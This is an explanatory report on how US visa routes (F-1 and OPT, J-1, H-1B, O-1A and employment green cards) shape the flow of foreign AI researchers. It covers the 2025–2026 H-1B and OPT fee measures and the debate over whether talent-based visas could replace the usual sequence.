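# How US visa pathways shape the flow of AI researchers, and whether the O-1 can substitute for restricted routes

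## The visas an AI researcher passes through

Foreign nationals who want to do artificial intelligence (AI) research in the United States need federal permission to study, work and settle there, and the government grants each under a separate legal category. American science relies heavily on people who have come through this system. More than 40 percent of the country's PhD holders in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) are foreign-born, according to O'Brien's *Closing America's Front Door* (2026). Immigrants founded 60 percent of the top US AI startups, according to Neufeld's *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (2025). O'Brien and Neufeld both work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group that favors admitting more skilled workers.

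Most foreign researchers arrive as students or exchange scholars, move to the H-1B, an employer-sponsored work visa, and later apply for a green card (permanent residence). Since September 2025 the government has imposed or proposed six-figure charges and new limits on some of these steps. Attention has turned to the O-1A, a visa for people of "extraordinary ability" that has no annual limit. Whether it can replace the usual sequence depends first on what each step does and for whom.

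### Petition, visa and status

US law divides what people usually call a "visa" for living and working in another country into a petition, a visa and a status. A petition is a request to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to classify a named person in a category. The employer usually files it. A visa is a consulate's permission to travel to the United States and ask for admission. Status is the right to be in the country under a category, subject to its rules on work and length of stay.

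For an H-1B worker hired from abroad, USCIS first approves the petition, then a State Department officer at a consulate decides whether to issue the visa, and finally a border officer at the airport decides whether to let the traveler in. Someone already in the country can skip the consulate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The H-1B Visa for Specialty Occupation Workers* (2025). The employer requests a change of status in the petition, and if USCIS agrees, the person can start the new job without a trip abroad. A change of status does not come with a visa, so a researcher who changes status and then flies home will generally need to visit a consulate before coming back.

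Students, exchange scholars and H-1B workers are all "nonimmigrants", people admitted temporarily and for a specific purpose. The Migration Policy Institute's *Temporary Visa Holders in the United States* (2026) counts more than 80 classes of nonimmigrant visa. Temporary status restricts what work the holder can do, and its drawbacks grow with time. Neufeld points out that a holder's child who turns 21 before a green card becomes available loses legal status.

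### From an American PhD to the green card queue

A student from India who wins a place in a machine-learning PhD program at an American university needs no employer and no petition. Once the university admits her, she applies at a consulate for an F-1, the student visa. As Neufeld described the rules in 2025, F-1 status lasts for the course of study, and she can do internships during it under Curricular Practical Training. *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld* (Neufeld, 2026), prepared for a congressional committee, reports that between 350,000 and 400,000 new students enter this way each year, and that over 70 percent of the immigrant founders of top US AI startups first came on student visas.

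After the degree, she can work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT). She applies herself, on the university's recommendation, and the job must relate to her field. OPT extends her F-1 status and is not a separate visa, so it involves no lottery. Because her degree is in a STEM subject, she can add a two-year STEM OPT extension, for three years in all. Neufeld told the committee that about 54 percent of F-1 graduates go into OPT, including 64 percent of those with STEM degrees. O'Brien notes that more college-educated professionals enter the US workforce through OPT each year than through any work visa program, including the H-1B.

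When the three years run out, she needs another status. Without one, she has to stop working and, unless she enrolls in a new course, leave the country. The usual next status is the H-1B, for "specialty occupations", meaning jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, describes the H-1B in *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates For FY 2025* (2025) as typically "the only practical way" for high-skilled foreigners, including international students, to work in the United States long term.

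She cannot apply for an H-1B on her own. An employer must petition for her, and most private employers are subject to a cap set by Congress of 65,000 new H-1B workers a year, plus 20,000 places for people with a master's degree or higher from a US university. Demand exceeds these places every year, so USCIS holds a lottery each spring. In 2026 employers had from March 4 to March 19 to register each candidate online and pay $215 apiece, according to USCIS's *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4* (2026). An employer whose candidate is selected then has at least 90 days to file the petition. It includes a form certified by the Labor Department, on which the employer promises to pay the local going rate for the job or what it pays similar staff, whichever is higher. The job can start on October 1.

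Employers submitted about 358,000 H-1B registrations in spring 2025, more than four for every place. A year later the count was roughly 211,600, or about five for every two places, according to the immigration lawyers Feng and Quill (2026) in *USCIS Announces FY2027 H-1B Cap Reached*. These two numbers are not directly comparable because the 358,000 includes every registration submitted. Feng and Quill compared the 2026 figure with 336,153 for the year before, which gives a fall of about 37 percent. The Miami Herald, citing USCIS, used 343,981 properly submitted registrations and calculated a fall of 38.5 percent. USCIS still received enough petitions to fill the places and announced on July 17 that it would hold no second draw, so anyone who missed out has to wait until March 2027.

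After an employer's registration is drawn in the H-1B lottery, the employer must still file a petition and have it approved. The Hoover Institution's *Who wins the H-1B lottery?* uses federal records of the lotteries for fiscal years 2021 to 2024 (each running from October to September). USCIS drew just under a third of registrations. Employers filed petitions for only about two-thirds of those, partly because several firms could register the same person, and one in five of all registrations ended in an approval. USCIS now draws people instead of registrations, which removed most of the advantage of multiple entries, and in 2026 it began to weight the draw by wage level.

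Our student's American doctorate gives her a second chance at selection, through the 20,000 places set aside for US graduate degrees, and three years of OPT gives an employer time to enter her two or three times. If each draw gave her the old odds of a little under one in three, her chance of selection would be about 53 percent after two draws and 68 percent after three. These estimates are rough because they ignore both the second chance from her degree and the new weighting, but they are roughly in line with Neufeld's testimony that 52 percent of people on STEM OPT eventually move to an H-1B. The rest include people who never wanted to stay and people who ran out of draws.

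An H-1B lasts three years, and a researcher can renew it once, for six years in total. It permits the job described in the petition. If another laboratory wants to hire her, it must file its own petition, but she does not re-enter the lottery because she has already been counted against the cap. Such moves are common. USCIS approved 68,167 petitions for workers changing employers in fiscal year 2025, according to New India Abroad's *H-1B petitions by Indian firms drop, US tech dominate FY2025 approvals*.

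Six years is the limit unless she has started on a green card. The American Immigration Council's *Employment-Based Visa Categories in the United States* describes three stages in the ordinary employment-based process. First, the employer gets the Labor Department to certify that no qualified American worker is available for the job at the prevailing wage. Next, the employer files an immigrant petition with USCIS. Finally, she applies for "adjustment of status", the change from temporary status to permanent residence without leaving the country.

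The queue comes between the second stage and the third. The government issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' spouses and children. Around 40,000 go to each of three skill-based categories: EB-1 for the most distinguished people and some multinational managers, EB-2 for those with advanced degrees or exceptional ability, and EB-3 for other workers. Fewer than half of the cards in these categories go to the workers themselves. A machine-learning PhD using the ordinary employer process will normally fall under EB-2.

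Besides capping the total number of green cards, Congress generally limits people born in any one country to 7 percent of each year's total. The limit is the same for every country, regardless of population. It applies by country of birth, so a researcher born in India who now holds a Canadian passport still waits in the Indian queue. More than a million approved petitions are waiting, and Neufeld puts the expected wait for Indians in EB-2 at over 100 years, so many of them will never reach the front. Chinese applicants have the next longest wait. A German-born researcher with the same degree and employer could get a green card long before an Indian or Chinese applicant.

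The H-1B is a workable visa for workers waiting for a green card because they can keep extending it past the sixth year once their case is under way. Neither OPT nor the J-1 exchange visa offers anything similar.

### The postdoc who trained abroad

A researcher who earned his PhD in Europe and accepts a postdoctoral position at an American university will most likely come on a J-1, the exchange-visitor visa that nearly all US-based postdocs hold. The J-1 also has no cap and requires no petition to USCIS. The university sponsors him, and he applies at a consulate. The program brings in about 300,000 new visitors a year, a third of them in high-skilled categories such as scholars, professors and researchers. His status can last up to five years, depending on the type of program, and it covers the research he came to do. Neufeld observes that companies with research operations could also host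 people like him, but few have made much use of the program.

When the J-1 ends, a minority of holders must go home for two years before they can take certain other visas, which is a disadvantage compared with the student. If he is not among them, he has the advantage that his university can petition for an H-1B at any time of year and skip the lottery. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) explains that this exemption covers universities, their affiliated nonprofits, and nonprofit and government research organizations. Lawyers call petitions from these employers cap-exempt and the rest cap-subject.

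If an AI company offers him a job, it has to register him in the lottery like any newcomer, because he has never counted against the cap. He has no American degree, so he isn't eligible for the 20,000 reserved places, and he has no OPT that would let him work while he waits to try again next spring. An academic post is the safe choice. Neufeld argues that universities have become a "default sanctuary" for this reason, and that the certainty of a visa discourages researchers from moving to industry or commercializing their own work.

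From the H-1B onward, his path is the same as hers. He joins the green card queue for his country of birth, and the queues for most European countries are much shorter.

### Categories that select on a person's record

Both of them might instead try one of the few visa categories based on a person's achievements. These are the categories people mean when they talk about replacing the H-1B.

The O-1A is a temporary visa for people with a record of extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. A US employer or agent, not the researcher, must file the petition, and can do so at any time of year. Status lasts up to three years at first, and the holder can renew it one year at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. A change of employer requires a new petition.

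The other three lead to a green card. EB-1A also requires extraordinary ability, but the researcher can petition without an employer or job offer. EB-1B is for outstanding professors and researchers and requires an employer, but the employer can skip the Labor Department's test of whether an American could fill the post. The EB-2 national interest waiver, or NIW, is for people with an advanced degree or exceptional ability whose work is important enough to the country for USCIS to waive the job offer and the Labor Department test.

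An approved petition in any of these three categories gives the researcher only a place in line. The annual totals and the per-country limit still apply, so an Indian-born scientist with an approved NIW petition waits in the same EB-2 queue as everyone else from India. While waiting, the scientist needs a temporary status such as the H-1B or the O-1A to work.

### How large the routes are, and whom the H-1B serves

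Neufeld's two papers give the approximate scale of each route.

| Route | Annual limit | Approximate size per year |
|---|---|---|
| F-1 | None | 350,000 to 400,000 new students |
| J-1 | None | 300,000 new visitors, of whom 100,000 are in high-skilled categories |
| H-1B | 85,000 new places, with universities and research nonprofits exempt | 120,000 new workers |
| O-1A | None | 10,000 |
| Employment-based green cards | About 140,000, family members included | 120,000 in the three skill-based categories, fewer than half of them to workers |

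By these figures, about twelve people get a new H-1B for every one who gets an O-1A. The O-1A number shows how many people have used the route so far, not a limit, but it gives an idea of how much the category would have to grow to substitute for the H-1B.

Much larger H-1B totals also circulate, but they are misleading because they include people who already hold the visa. USCIS approved 328,185 H-1B petitions in fiscal year 2025, according to its annual report to Congress, *Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Only 114,806 of these were for initial employment, according to New India Abroad. Nearly all the others were for people who already held an H-1B and were extending it, changing employer or amending the terms. Almost a quarter of the approvals, 76,490, were for at least a second extension for the same worker, according to the USCIS report. This gives a rough measure of how many approvals come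 from the green card queue. With a three-year visa and one three-year renewal, a second extension usually falls after year six, when as a rule only people with a green card case under way can still extend.

Even among initial H-1B approvals, about half go to people already in the United States who are changing from another status, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments* (2025). By its figures, 69 percent of the 386,000 approvals in fiscal year 2023 were for continuing employment. If half of the rest went to workers coming from abroad, they received about 60,000 approvals, or roughly one in six. So employers use the H-1B at least as much to keep people as to recruit them.

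This is even more true of people with doctorates. In the Hoover Institution's lottery data, 72 percent of successful petitions for doctorate holders were for people already in the country on an F-1, 12 percent were for people there on a different status, and 16 percent were for people abroad. Among workers whose highest degree was a bachelor's, 74 percent were hired from overseas. The reason is mostly timing. A company can put a new PhD to work on OPT within weeks of graduation and enter the lottery afterward, whereas a candidate in Bangalore or Zurich has to win the lottery before starting.

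Hoover's records exclude universities and research institutes, which hire outside the lottery and recruit from abroad on a larger scale. Neufeld reports that between 2017 and 2022, cap-exempt organizations used the H-1B to bring in 14,000 PhDs who were not already in the United States.

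## How the H-1B and student work routes have been restricted

In September 2025, the government announced a $100,000 H-1B charge for workers coming from abroad, with no general exception for universities. Two later proposals would add charges for graduates already in the country. In early December 2026, nobody owed any of these charges, because federal courts had blocked the first and the other two were still proposals. Several restrictions that carry no charge had gone ahead by then.

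| Measure | Whom it covers | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B payment | New H-1B workers coming from abroad, including to universities | President's power to restrict entry | Blocked in court and suspended |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | All cap-subject petitions, wherever the worker is | DHS's power to recover costs through fees | Proposed August 2026 |
| Lottery weighted by wage | All cap-subject registrations | DHS regulation | In force since the March 2026 lottery |
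| OPT fees of $70,000 and $30,000 | F-1 students and graduates | DHS's power to set conditions on temporary stays | Proposed October 2026 |
| Narrower internship rules | F-1 students before graduation | Agency guidance | In force since August 2026 |
| Four-year limit on stays | F-1 students and J-1 scholars | DHS regulation | Made final in summer 2026 |
| Travel ban | People from 39 countries | President's power to restrict entry | In force |

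### The $100,000 payment

President Trump signed the proclamation on September 19, 2025, and it took effect two days later. For one year, it barred new H-1B workers from entering the United States unless their employers had paid $100,000. Before then, most petitions cost less than $3,600, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. Trump relied on a statute that lets the president suspend or restrict the entry of foreigners whose admission he finds harmful to the country's interests.

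At first the $100,000 payment seemed to apply to every new petition. USCIS narrowed it in guidance issued on October 20, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarizes in *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*. Employers had to pay for people who were outside the country and had no valid H-1B visa. They did not have to pay for someone already in the United States whose change of status USCIS approved, and that person could later travel, get a visa on the approved petition and return without triggering the payment. So an employer owed nothing extra for moving a new PhD from OPT to an H-1B, but owed $100,000 for hiring the same person from Zurich. USCIS allowed exceptions in the national interest but called them "extraordinarily rare".

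Three groups of plaintiffs sued, and the first ruling went to the government. On December 23, 2025, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington, DC, rejected a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities. Howell held that Congress had given the president broad power over entry, and that the payment served a different purpose from the H-1B fees Congress had set and so did not override them. According to the National Law Review, the court required only a rational connection between the proclamation's aims and a legitimate government interest. The plaintiffs appealed. Law360's *Chamber of Commerce v. DHS* reported that two of the appeal judges at the March 2026 hearing seemed uneasy with the government's argument that courts could not review the proclamation at all. The appeal was still open in July.

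Twenty states won the opposite result in Massachusetts on June 8, 2026. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled that the payment was a tax, and that the power to restrict entry does not include the power to tax. Howell had treated the payment as a condition of entry. Sorokin relied on a recent Supreme Court decision, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, for the principle that only Congress can impose taxes, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). He also found that the agencies had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires them to publish a draft of a new rule and consider public comments.

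An appeals court put Sorokin's order on hold within days, so USCIS could again require the payment until the court lifted the hold on July 24, according to the University of Michigan International Center's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026). The court ruled only on whether the government deserved emergency relief. It has yet to decide whether the payment is lawful, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision*.

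On September 18 the president extended the proclamation to September 21, 2027, without addressing the rulings against it. On September 30 Judge Haywood Gilliam in California, hearing the third lawsuit, barred the agencies from enforcing the payment under either proclamation until they go through notice and comment. Gilliam left the proclamations in place and did not decide whether the payment was a tax, according to the Justice Action Center, which represents some of the plaintiffs. The American Institute of Physics reported in late November, in *Visa and immigration policy*, that DHS had suspended the payment while the litigation continues.

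To collect the payment again, the government would need to overcome both orders. It could satisfy the California ruling by putting the payment through notice and comment, but that would not resolve the Massachusetts finding that the president cannot impose a tax. Winning the Washington appeal would not by itself lift either order, though it would make Supreme Court review more likely.

### How employers responded

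While the payment applied, employers filed 91.2 percent fewer petitions for H-1B workers abroad, according to DHS figures cited by the Institute for Progress. The drop was 81 percent in the first full month and more than 97 percent in the last, so employers did not return after the initial shock.

Total H-1B activity fell much less. Employers submitted 426,659 of the wage forms that the Labor Department certifies for H-1B petitions between October 2025 and June 2026, down 8.8 percent from the previous fiscal year, according to the department's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026). More than half came in the last three months, when lottery winners file their petitions.

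The small decline is a poor measure of new hiring. Employers also need the form for extensions and job changes, which were not subject to the payment, and for two smaller visa categories. One form can cover many positions, including ones the employer never fills. The department certified 71,203 positions for Qualcomm alone, not far short of the annual cap.

The same limits apply to a much-quoted finding about AI companies. In *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, Munis (2026) compared the number of certified forms in the first quarter of 2026 with the number a year earlier. Nvidia's rose 19 percent to about 765, OpenAI's more than tripled, and Anthropic's went from roughly 10 to nearly 60. The numbers fell steeply at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and less at Meta and Apple. Munis concluded that the AI companies were "paying up".

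The filings suggest that the payment did not stop well-funded AI companies from sponsoring foreign researchers. But they are limited evidence of its effect, because they include promotions and transfers, and most people already in the country were exempt. Anthropic and OpenAI were also growing fast, so they would probably have filed more forms anyway. Bloomberg Law reported in February 2026 that few US businesses had paid, in an article listed by the Justice Action Center. Companies could avoid the payment by hiring people who already held an H-1B or by applying for other kinds of visa, and the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Munis, reported that they were doing both.

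Employers now face closer scrutiny as well. An executive order of September 18, 2026, directs agencies reviewing H-1B cases to consider whether the employer has laid off similar American workers in the past year or plans to (National Immigration Forum, *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program*, 2026). This could affect large technology companies that cut some teams while expanding their AI research. Since January 2026, a directive from the Texas governor has required the state's public universities to get written permission from a state commission before sponsoring anyone for an H-1B.

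### The proposed $103,265 fee

In August 2026 DHS proposed a second six-figure charge, which it says rests on a "different authority" from the first. Employers would pay $103,265 with every cap-subject petition, on top of existing fees. The Institute for Progress calculates that a typical company with more than 25 employees would pay $106,860 per petition, up from $3,595. The comment period closed on September 24, and in early December the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103K fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* still listed the rule as proposed. According to Ogletree Deakins (2026), the fee will apply to the spring 2027 lottery if DHS finalizes the rule in time.

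The proposed fee would cover different researchers from the first payment. A company would owe it for a graduate already working there on OPT, even one with an American doctorate. Universities and other cap-exempt employers would owe nothing, whether the researcher was in the United States or abroad. The fee would not apply to extensions, or to workers already counted against the cap who change employers. A company that paid would therefore risk losing the researcher to a rival that owed nothing. It would also get no refund if USCIS denied the petition, according to an immigration lawyer cited in *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee* (McKenzie, 2026).

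A company recruiting from abroad could owe both charges, because DHS has said that employers covered by both would have to pay both if the courts revive the first. When the proposal came out, Fisher Phillips considered this unlikely in *DHS Proposes New $100K H-1B Fee Through Formal Rulemaking* (2026), because the proclamation was due to expire first. The proclamation has since been extended to September 2027, so an overseas hire from the 2027 lottery could now cost $203,265 in these two charges alone.

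DHS reached its figure by dividing $8.78 billion in yearly costs by 85,000 petitions. Only about a third of the money would go to USCIS, with another third going to the immigration courts and most of the rest to immigration enforcement and the Labor Department. The legal dispute is over whether DHS can make H-1B employers fund all of this. The statute allows fees that recover the "full costs" of providing "adjudication and naturalization services". DHS reads this as covering the whole legal immigration system, across several agencies. The Institute for Progress replies that the words cover the work of deciding applications, and that Congress already funds much of the other work directly. It estimates that an employer would pay about 175 times what USCIS spends to decide an H-1B petition. DHS concedes that it has never before set a fee to pay for costs that Congress has generally covered.

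The revenue estimate also assumes that employers will keep filing 85,000 petitions a year. In the spring 2025 lottery, USCIS received 343,981 registrations and needed to select about 120,000 of them to end up with 85,000 approvals, so registrations could fall by about 65 percent and still fill the cap.

How far they would drop depends partly on whether H-1B workers earn less than comparable Americans. The economist George Borjas estimates that they earn 16 percent less. If so, employers save money on each one and would pay a large fee to keep hiring them. In Borjas's model, a $100,000 fee cuts demand by 63 percent, leaving just about enough to fill the cap. Other economists dispute the wage gap. Michael Clemens finds that H-1B workers earn 6 percent more than comparable Americans. When the Institute for Progress put that number into Borjas's model, demand fell by 78 percent and approvals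 by 38 percent. In the institute's own survey of regular H-1B sponsors, the median employer expected to file 77.5 percent fewer petitions.

The institute also extrapolates from the 91 percent drop in overseas petitions to a 75 percent cut in approvals. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the drop must reflect employers avoiding the first payment by hiring people already in the country. Companies could avoid the proposed fee only by using another visa.

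These estimates describe the average H-1B employer, and an AI company hiring a few hundred researchers is far from average. If enough other employers dropped out, there would be no lottery, and a rich laboratory could be sure of a place for $103,265. The institute accepts that some higher fee could direct places to the workers employers value most. Startups would find it harder to pay, as would nonprofits that do not count as research organizations.

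### A lottery weighted by wage

The H-1B lottery now favors well-paid researchers. The Department of Homeland Security proposed the change in *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), published the final rule on December 29, 2025, and first used the new system in March 2026. The Labor Department sets four wage levels for each occupation and area, with Level I the lowest. A registration gets one entry in the draw for each level the offered salary reaches, so an offer at Level IV gets four entries.

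A person with four entries is less than four times as likely to be selected as a person with one, because each person can be selected only once. The odds also depend on how many people register and at what levels. Suppose 30 percent of registrations are at Level I, 50 percent at Level II, 15 percent at Level III and 5 percent at Level IV, and USCIS draws entries until it has selected 120,000 people. With the 211,600 registrations of spring 2026, each entry has about a 63 percent chance of not being drawn. A new PhD with a Level I salary has one entry, so her chance of selection is about 37 percent. At Level IV, the chance that none of her four entries is drawn is 0.63⁴, or about 16 percent, so her chance of selection is about 84 percent.

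| Wage level | Entries | Chance with 211,600 registrations (2026) | Chance with 343,981 registrations (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 37% | 20% |
| II | 2 | 60% | 37% |
| III | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| IV | 4 | 84% | 60% |

Under an unweighted lottery, everyone would have a 57 percent chance with the 2026 numbers and a 35 percent chance with the 2025 numbers. The assumed mix of wage levels affects the odds, but less than the number of registrations does. If employers offered higher salaries, with 15, 40, 25 and 20 percent of registrations at the four levels, the 2026 odds would fall to 30 percent at Level I and 76 percent at Level IV. The calculation ignores the extra 20,000 places for people with American graduate degrees, which would improve the student's odds at any salary.

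Three years of OPT allow a graduate to enter the lottery three times, which partly makes up for a low wage level. With the 2026 numbers, three tries at Level I give a 75 percent chance of winning at least once. If registrations returned to their 2025 level, that chance would drop to 50 percent, compared with more than 90 percent at Level IV. A PhD with an offer from a leading AI company will probably be near the top of the wage scale, but one who joins a startup on a modest salary, perhaps with shares making up the difference, may not be. The Labor Department has also proposed revising the wage scales. If it raises them, some researchers will fall to a lower level without any change in pay.

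### Internships, length of stay and nationality

Students now face restrictions before they graduate. Many machine-learning PhD students do a summer internship at a company, usually under Curricular Practical Training (CPT). On August 24, 2026, the office that oversees student visas issued guidance allowing CPT only if every student in the program must complete the internship to graduate. Few research doctorates have such a requirement. Harvard, MIT, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Washington paused some authorizations in response, according to the National Immigration Forum.

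In *DHS signals heightened scrutiny of CPT programs as additional H-1B changes loom*, the lawyers Mitropoulos and Richard (2026) warn that the guidance stresses the consequences of authorizing CPT improperly, both for institutions and for staff personally. They advise universities to review any optional or elective internship, a category that includes most summer internships at AI laboratories.

DHS has also ended the system that let students stay for as long as their course lasted. It proposed the change in *Establishing a Fixed Time Period of Admission and an Extension of Stay* (2025) and made it final in the summer of 2026, according to McKenzie. Students and exchange visitors now get at most four years at a time. Most American doctorates take longer, so a typical PhD student will have to apply for an extension partway through, whereas before, the university could simply update her record.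 The 2025 proposal also cut the time graduates have to leave after finishing their studies and training from 60 days to 30, according to *Proposed Changes to F-1, J-1, (students) and I Nonimmigrant Classifications*. Graduates without OPT have to find another status in that time.

Some researchers may be unable to use the H-1B route because of their nationality. The administration bans travel from 39 countries, according to an October 2026 Stateline report summarized by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. USCIS can approve a petition for a researcher from one of these countries, but a consulate will refuse the visa if the ban covers that category. Switching from the H-1B to the O-1A would not help that researcher, who would still need a visa to enter from abroad. Consulates have also expanded their checks of H-1B applicants' online activity, according to the same report.

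### The proposed OPT fees and the price of the usual sequence

In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made the proposal with the widest reach for new graduates. *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. DHS says the fees are meant to prevent fraud and protect American workers. It relies on its general power to set the time and conditions of temporary stays rather than the cost-recovery power behind the H-1B fee, so a court could strike down one fee and uphold the other.

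OPT costs so little now that graduates use it by default, even if they could qualify for another route. A $70,000 fee would make those graduates choose between OPT and the alternatives. It would also affect internships, because students can use OPT before they graduate. A PhD student who can no longer get CPT for a summer at a company could use part of her OPT year instead, but under the proposal doing so would trigger the first fee.

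If both proposals took effect and the two-year STEM extension counted as a later period of OPT, the student from India who finishes a machine-learning PhD, works for a company for three years and then moves to an H-1B there would incur fees of $70,000, then $30,000, then $103,265. The total would be $203,265. If she went straight from F-1 status to an O-1A, she would incur none of these fees. Ordinary filing costs would be extra in both cases.

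| Route after the degree or postdoc | OPT fees | H-1B fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, STEM OPT, then company H-1B | $100,000 | $103,265 | $203,265 |
| One year of OPT, then company H-1B | $70,000 | $103,265 | $173,265 |
| J-1 postdoc, then company H-1B | None | $103,265 | $103,265 |
| One year of OPT, then O-1A | $70,000 | None | $70,000 |
| F-1 straight to university H-1B | None | None | None |
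| F-1 straight to O-1A | None | None | None |

The timing of the charges matters almost as much as the total. The OPT fees would come due before anyone knew whether the graduate would be selected in the H-1B lottery. On the odds above, between a quarter and a half of graduates at Level I would lose three draws in a row, after $100,000 in fees, unless the H-1B fee had reduced the number of competing applicants. An employer that expected to sponsor a graduate eventually would therefore have a strong reason to try for an O-1A first. But to avoid every charge, she would need a record of extraordinary ability by the time she graduated. If she needed even one year of work to build that record, she would already owe $70,000.

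## Four views on whether talent-based routes can take over

Writers on high-skilled immigration disagree about how many researchers could move straight to the O-1A, and some think it would matter little either way. They also disagree about what a good result would be. A system that admitted the few hundred most accomplished AI scientists and turned away most other applicants would satisfy some and alarm others.

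### The best researchers already have a route

The case for relying on talent-based routes starts from the idea that a small number of people account for most progress in AI. What companies pay is consistent with this idea. Meta, for example, has reportedly given some of its top AI staff packages worth more than $100 million (Fortune, 2025). Such researchers tend to have written influential papers or played a leading role in building a well-known system, which is the sort of record O-1A applicants need. The visa has no annual limit, so employers don't have to win a lottery to hire them.

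Ilana Mercer, a longtime critic of the H-1B, argues on her website, Barely a Blog, that the O-1 already gives companies unlimited access to a limited pool of talent, so they cannot claim to need the H-1B to hire such people. She notes that immigration lawyers made a similar point in a 2018 Forbes article. They disputed the idea that Congress meant the H-1B for the best and brightest, because a visa for those people already existed.

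Norman Matloff, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, supplied data for this position in his 2013 paper *Are foreign students the ‘best and brightest’?* The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, published it. Matloff used a 2003 federal survey to compare US-born computer scientists and electrical engineers with those who first came to the country as foreign students. Employers may underpay people whose visas tie them to a job, so he limited the salary comparison to former students who had become citizens or permanent residents. In computer science, these former students earned about 6 percent less than US-born workers of the same age and education. In electrical engineering, he found no significant difference. In both fields, the former students were less likely to work in research and development.

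Matloff concluded that most foreign students are no more talented than their American peers, and that the law should make it easy for the exceptional ones to come. He listed the O-1, the EB-1 green card and the national interest waiver as categories meant for them, but accepted that the criteria for some of these might be too strict. He suggested moving some green cards from EB-3 to EB-2 and creating a new route for anyone with a job offer far enough above the prevailing wage. His starting point for a software engineer was about one and a half times that wage.

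Matloff's survey is 23 years old and mostly describes averages, which are a poor guide to a field where a few people may matter most. Two groups with the same average salary can contain very different numbers of outstanding scientists. Matloff partly anticipated this problem by looking at dissertation awards, where he again found no foreign advantage. But those awards covered all of computing and predate the current AI industry.

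President Trump made a related argument when he announced the $100,000 payment in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), which does not mention the O-1. He claimed that cheap labor had crowded out the most skilled H-1B workers, and that a higher price would curb this "while still permitting companies to hire the best of the best". A flat charge falls hardest on low-paid jobs. Spread over a three-year visa, the later $103,265 proposal comes to about $34,400 a year, which is about a third of a $100,000 salary but only 7 percent of a $500,000 one. If employers of cheap labor dropped out, the H-1B would become something like a talent-based route. RAND's *Requiem for a Visa* anticipates this outcome, with the H-1B surviving as an expensive option for the rare "distinguished" developer.

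But an employer compares the fee with the profit it expects from a worker, and a talented worker is not always the most profitable one. Suppose a company pays a programmer $110,000 a year for work worth $150,000. It gains $120,000 over three years, so it will pay the fee. A startup that pays a researcher $400,000 a year for work worth $420,000 gains only $60,000 over the same period, so it will not pay the fee.

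The Economic Policy Institute's *The H-1B visa program is important but broken* makes much the same objection. Its author had co-written a study that the proclamation seemed to cite, but opposed the payment because companies that underpay could absorb it more easily than startups offering fair wages. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, predicted that it would "kneecap startups and bodyshops" (firms that hire out programmers to other companies) "the same", while large technology companies would barely notice. *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also expected the cost to be prohibitive for many firms.

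Selecting by salary has much wider support than selecting by fee. *Elon Musk Is Right about H-1Bs*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, recommends giving H-1Bs to the highest-paid candidates first. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on DHS weighted selection process for cap-subject H–1B petitions* explains why pay might reveal talent: nobody can measure a skill shortage directly, but an employer that pays a foreign worker well above what comparable Americans earn probably could not find the skill in the US.

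Neufeld also favors ranking candidates by pay, but he objects that the new weighted lottery compares salaries only within an occupation. A mid-career acupuncturist earning $68,000 therefore gets better odds than a young pediatric surgeon earning $260,000. A new PhD at an AI company could similarly lose out to an experienced worker in a lower-paid occupation.

Immigration lawyers argue in the National Law Review that experienced AI professionals often dismiss the O-1 because they misunderstand who qualifies. If so, more people could use the visa than the small number who do today. Lawyers have an interest in encouraging these petitions because they earn fees from them, but the claim is plausible while OPT remains the easy default.

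### Talent arrives before its record does

The Institute for Progress argues that this approach selects people too late. In his testimony, Neufeld called universities the country's "front door" for talent and described the H-1B and green cards mainly as ways to keep people already in the country. A 22-year-old applying to a machine-learning PhD program has usually published little or nothing, so she cannot qualify for a visa based on past achievement, and no visa officer can tell whether she will become a leading researcher. A university can still take a chance on her because the F-1 requires admission to a school rather than a record of achievement.

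Neufeld illustrates this with two scientists. Katalin Karikó came from Hungary in 1985 and spent decades at American universities on the research behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. Erdal Arikan trained at Caltech and MIT and wanted to stay, but could not get a green card and returned to Turkey. His later work on polar codes, a method of correcting errors in transmitted data, became a foundation of China's 5G industry. Their most valuable work came long after the government had to decide whether to let them stay. Neufeld picked these cases because of how they turned out, so they cannot show how often unproven scientists go on to do comparable work.

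*Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2025) treats the sequence from enrollment through OPT to the H-1B as a single pipeline. Narrowing any part of it reduces the number of people who can later qualify for other routes. If a department that used to admit 100 foreign doctoral students a year admits 67, its pool of potential O-1A applicants will eventually shrink by about a third, and USCIS could not make up the difference even by approving every petition.

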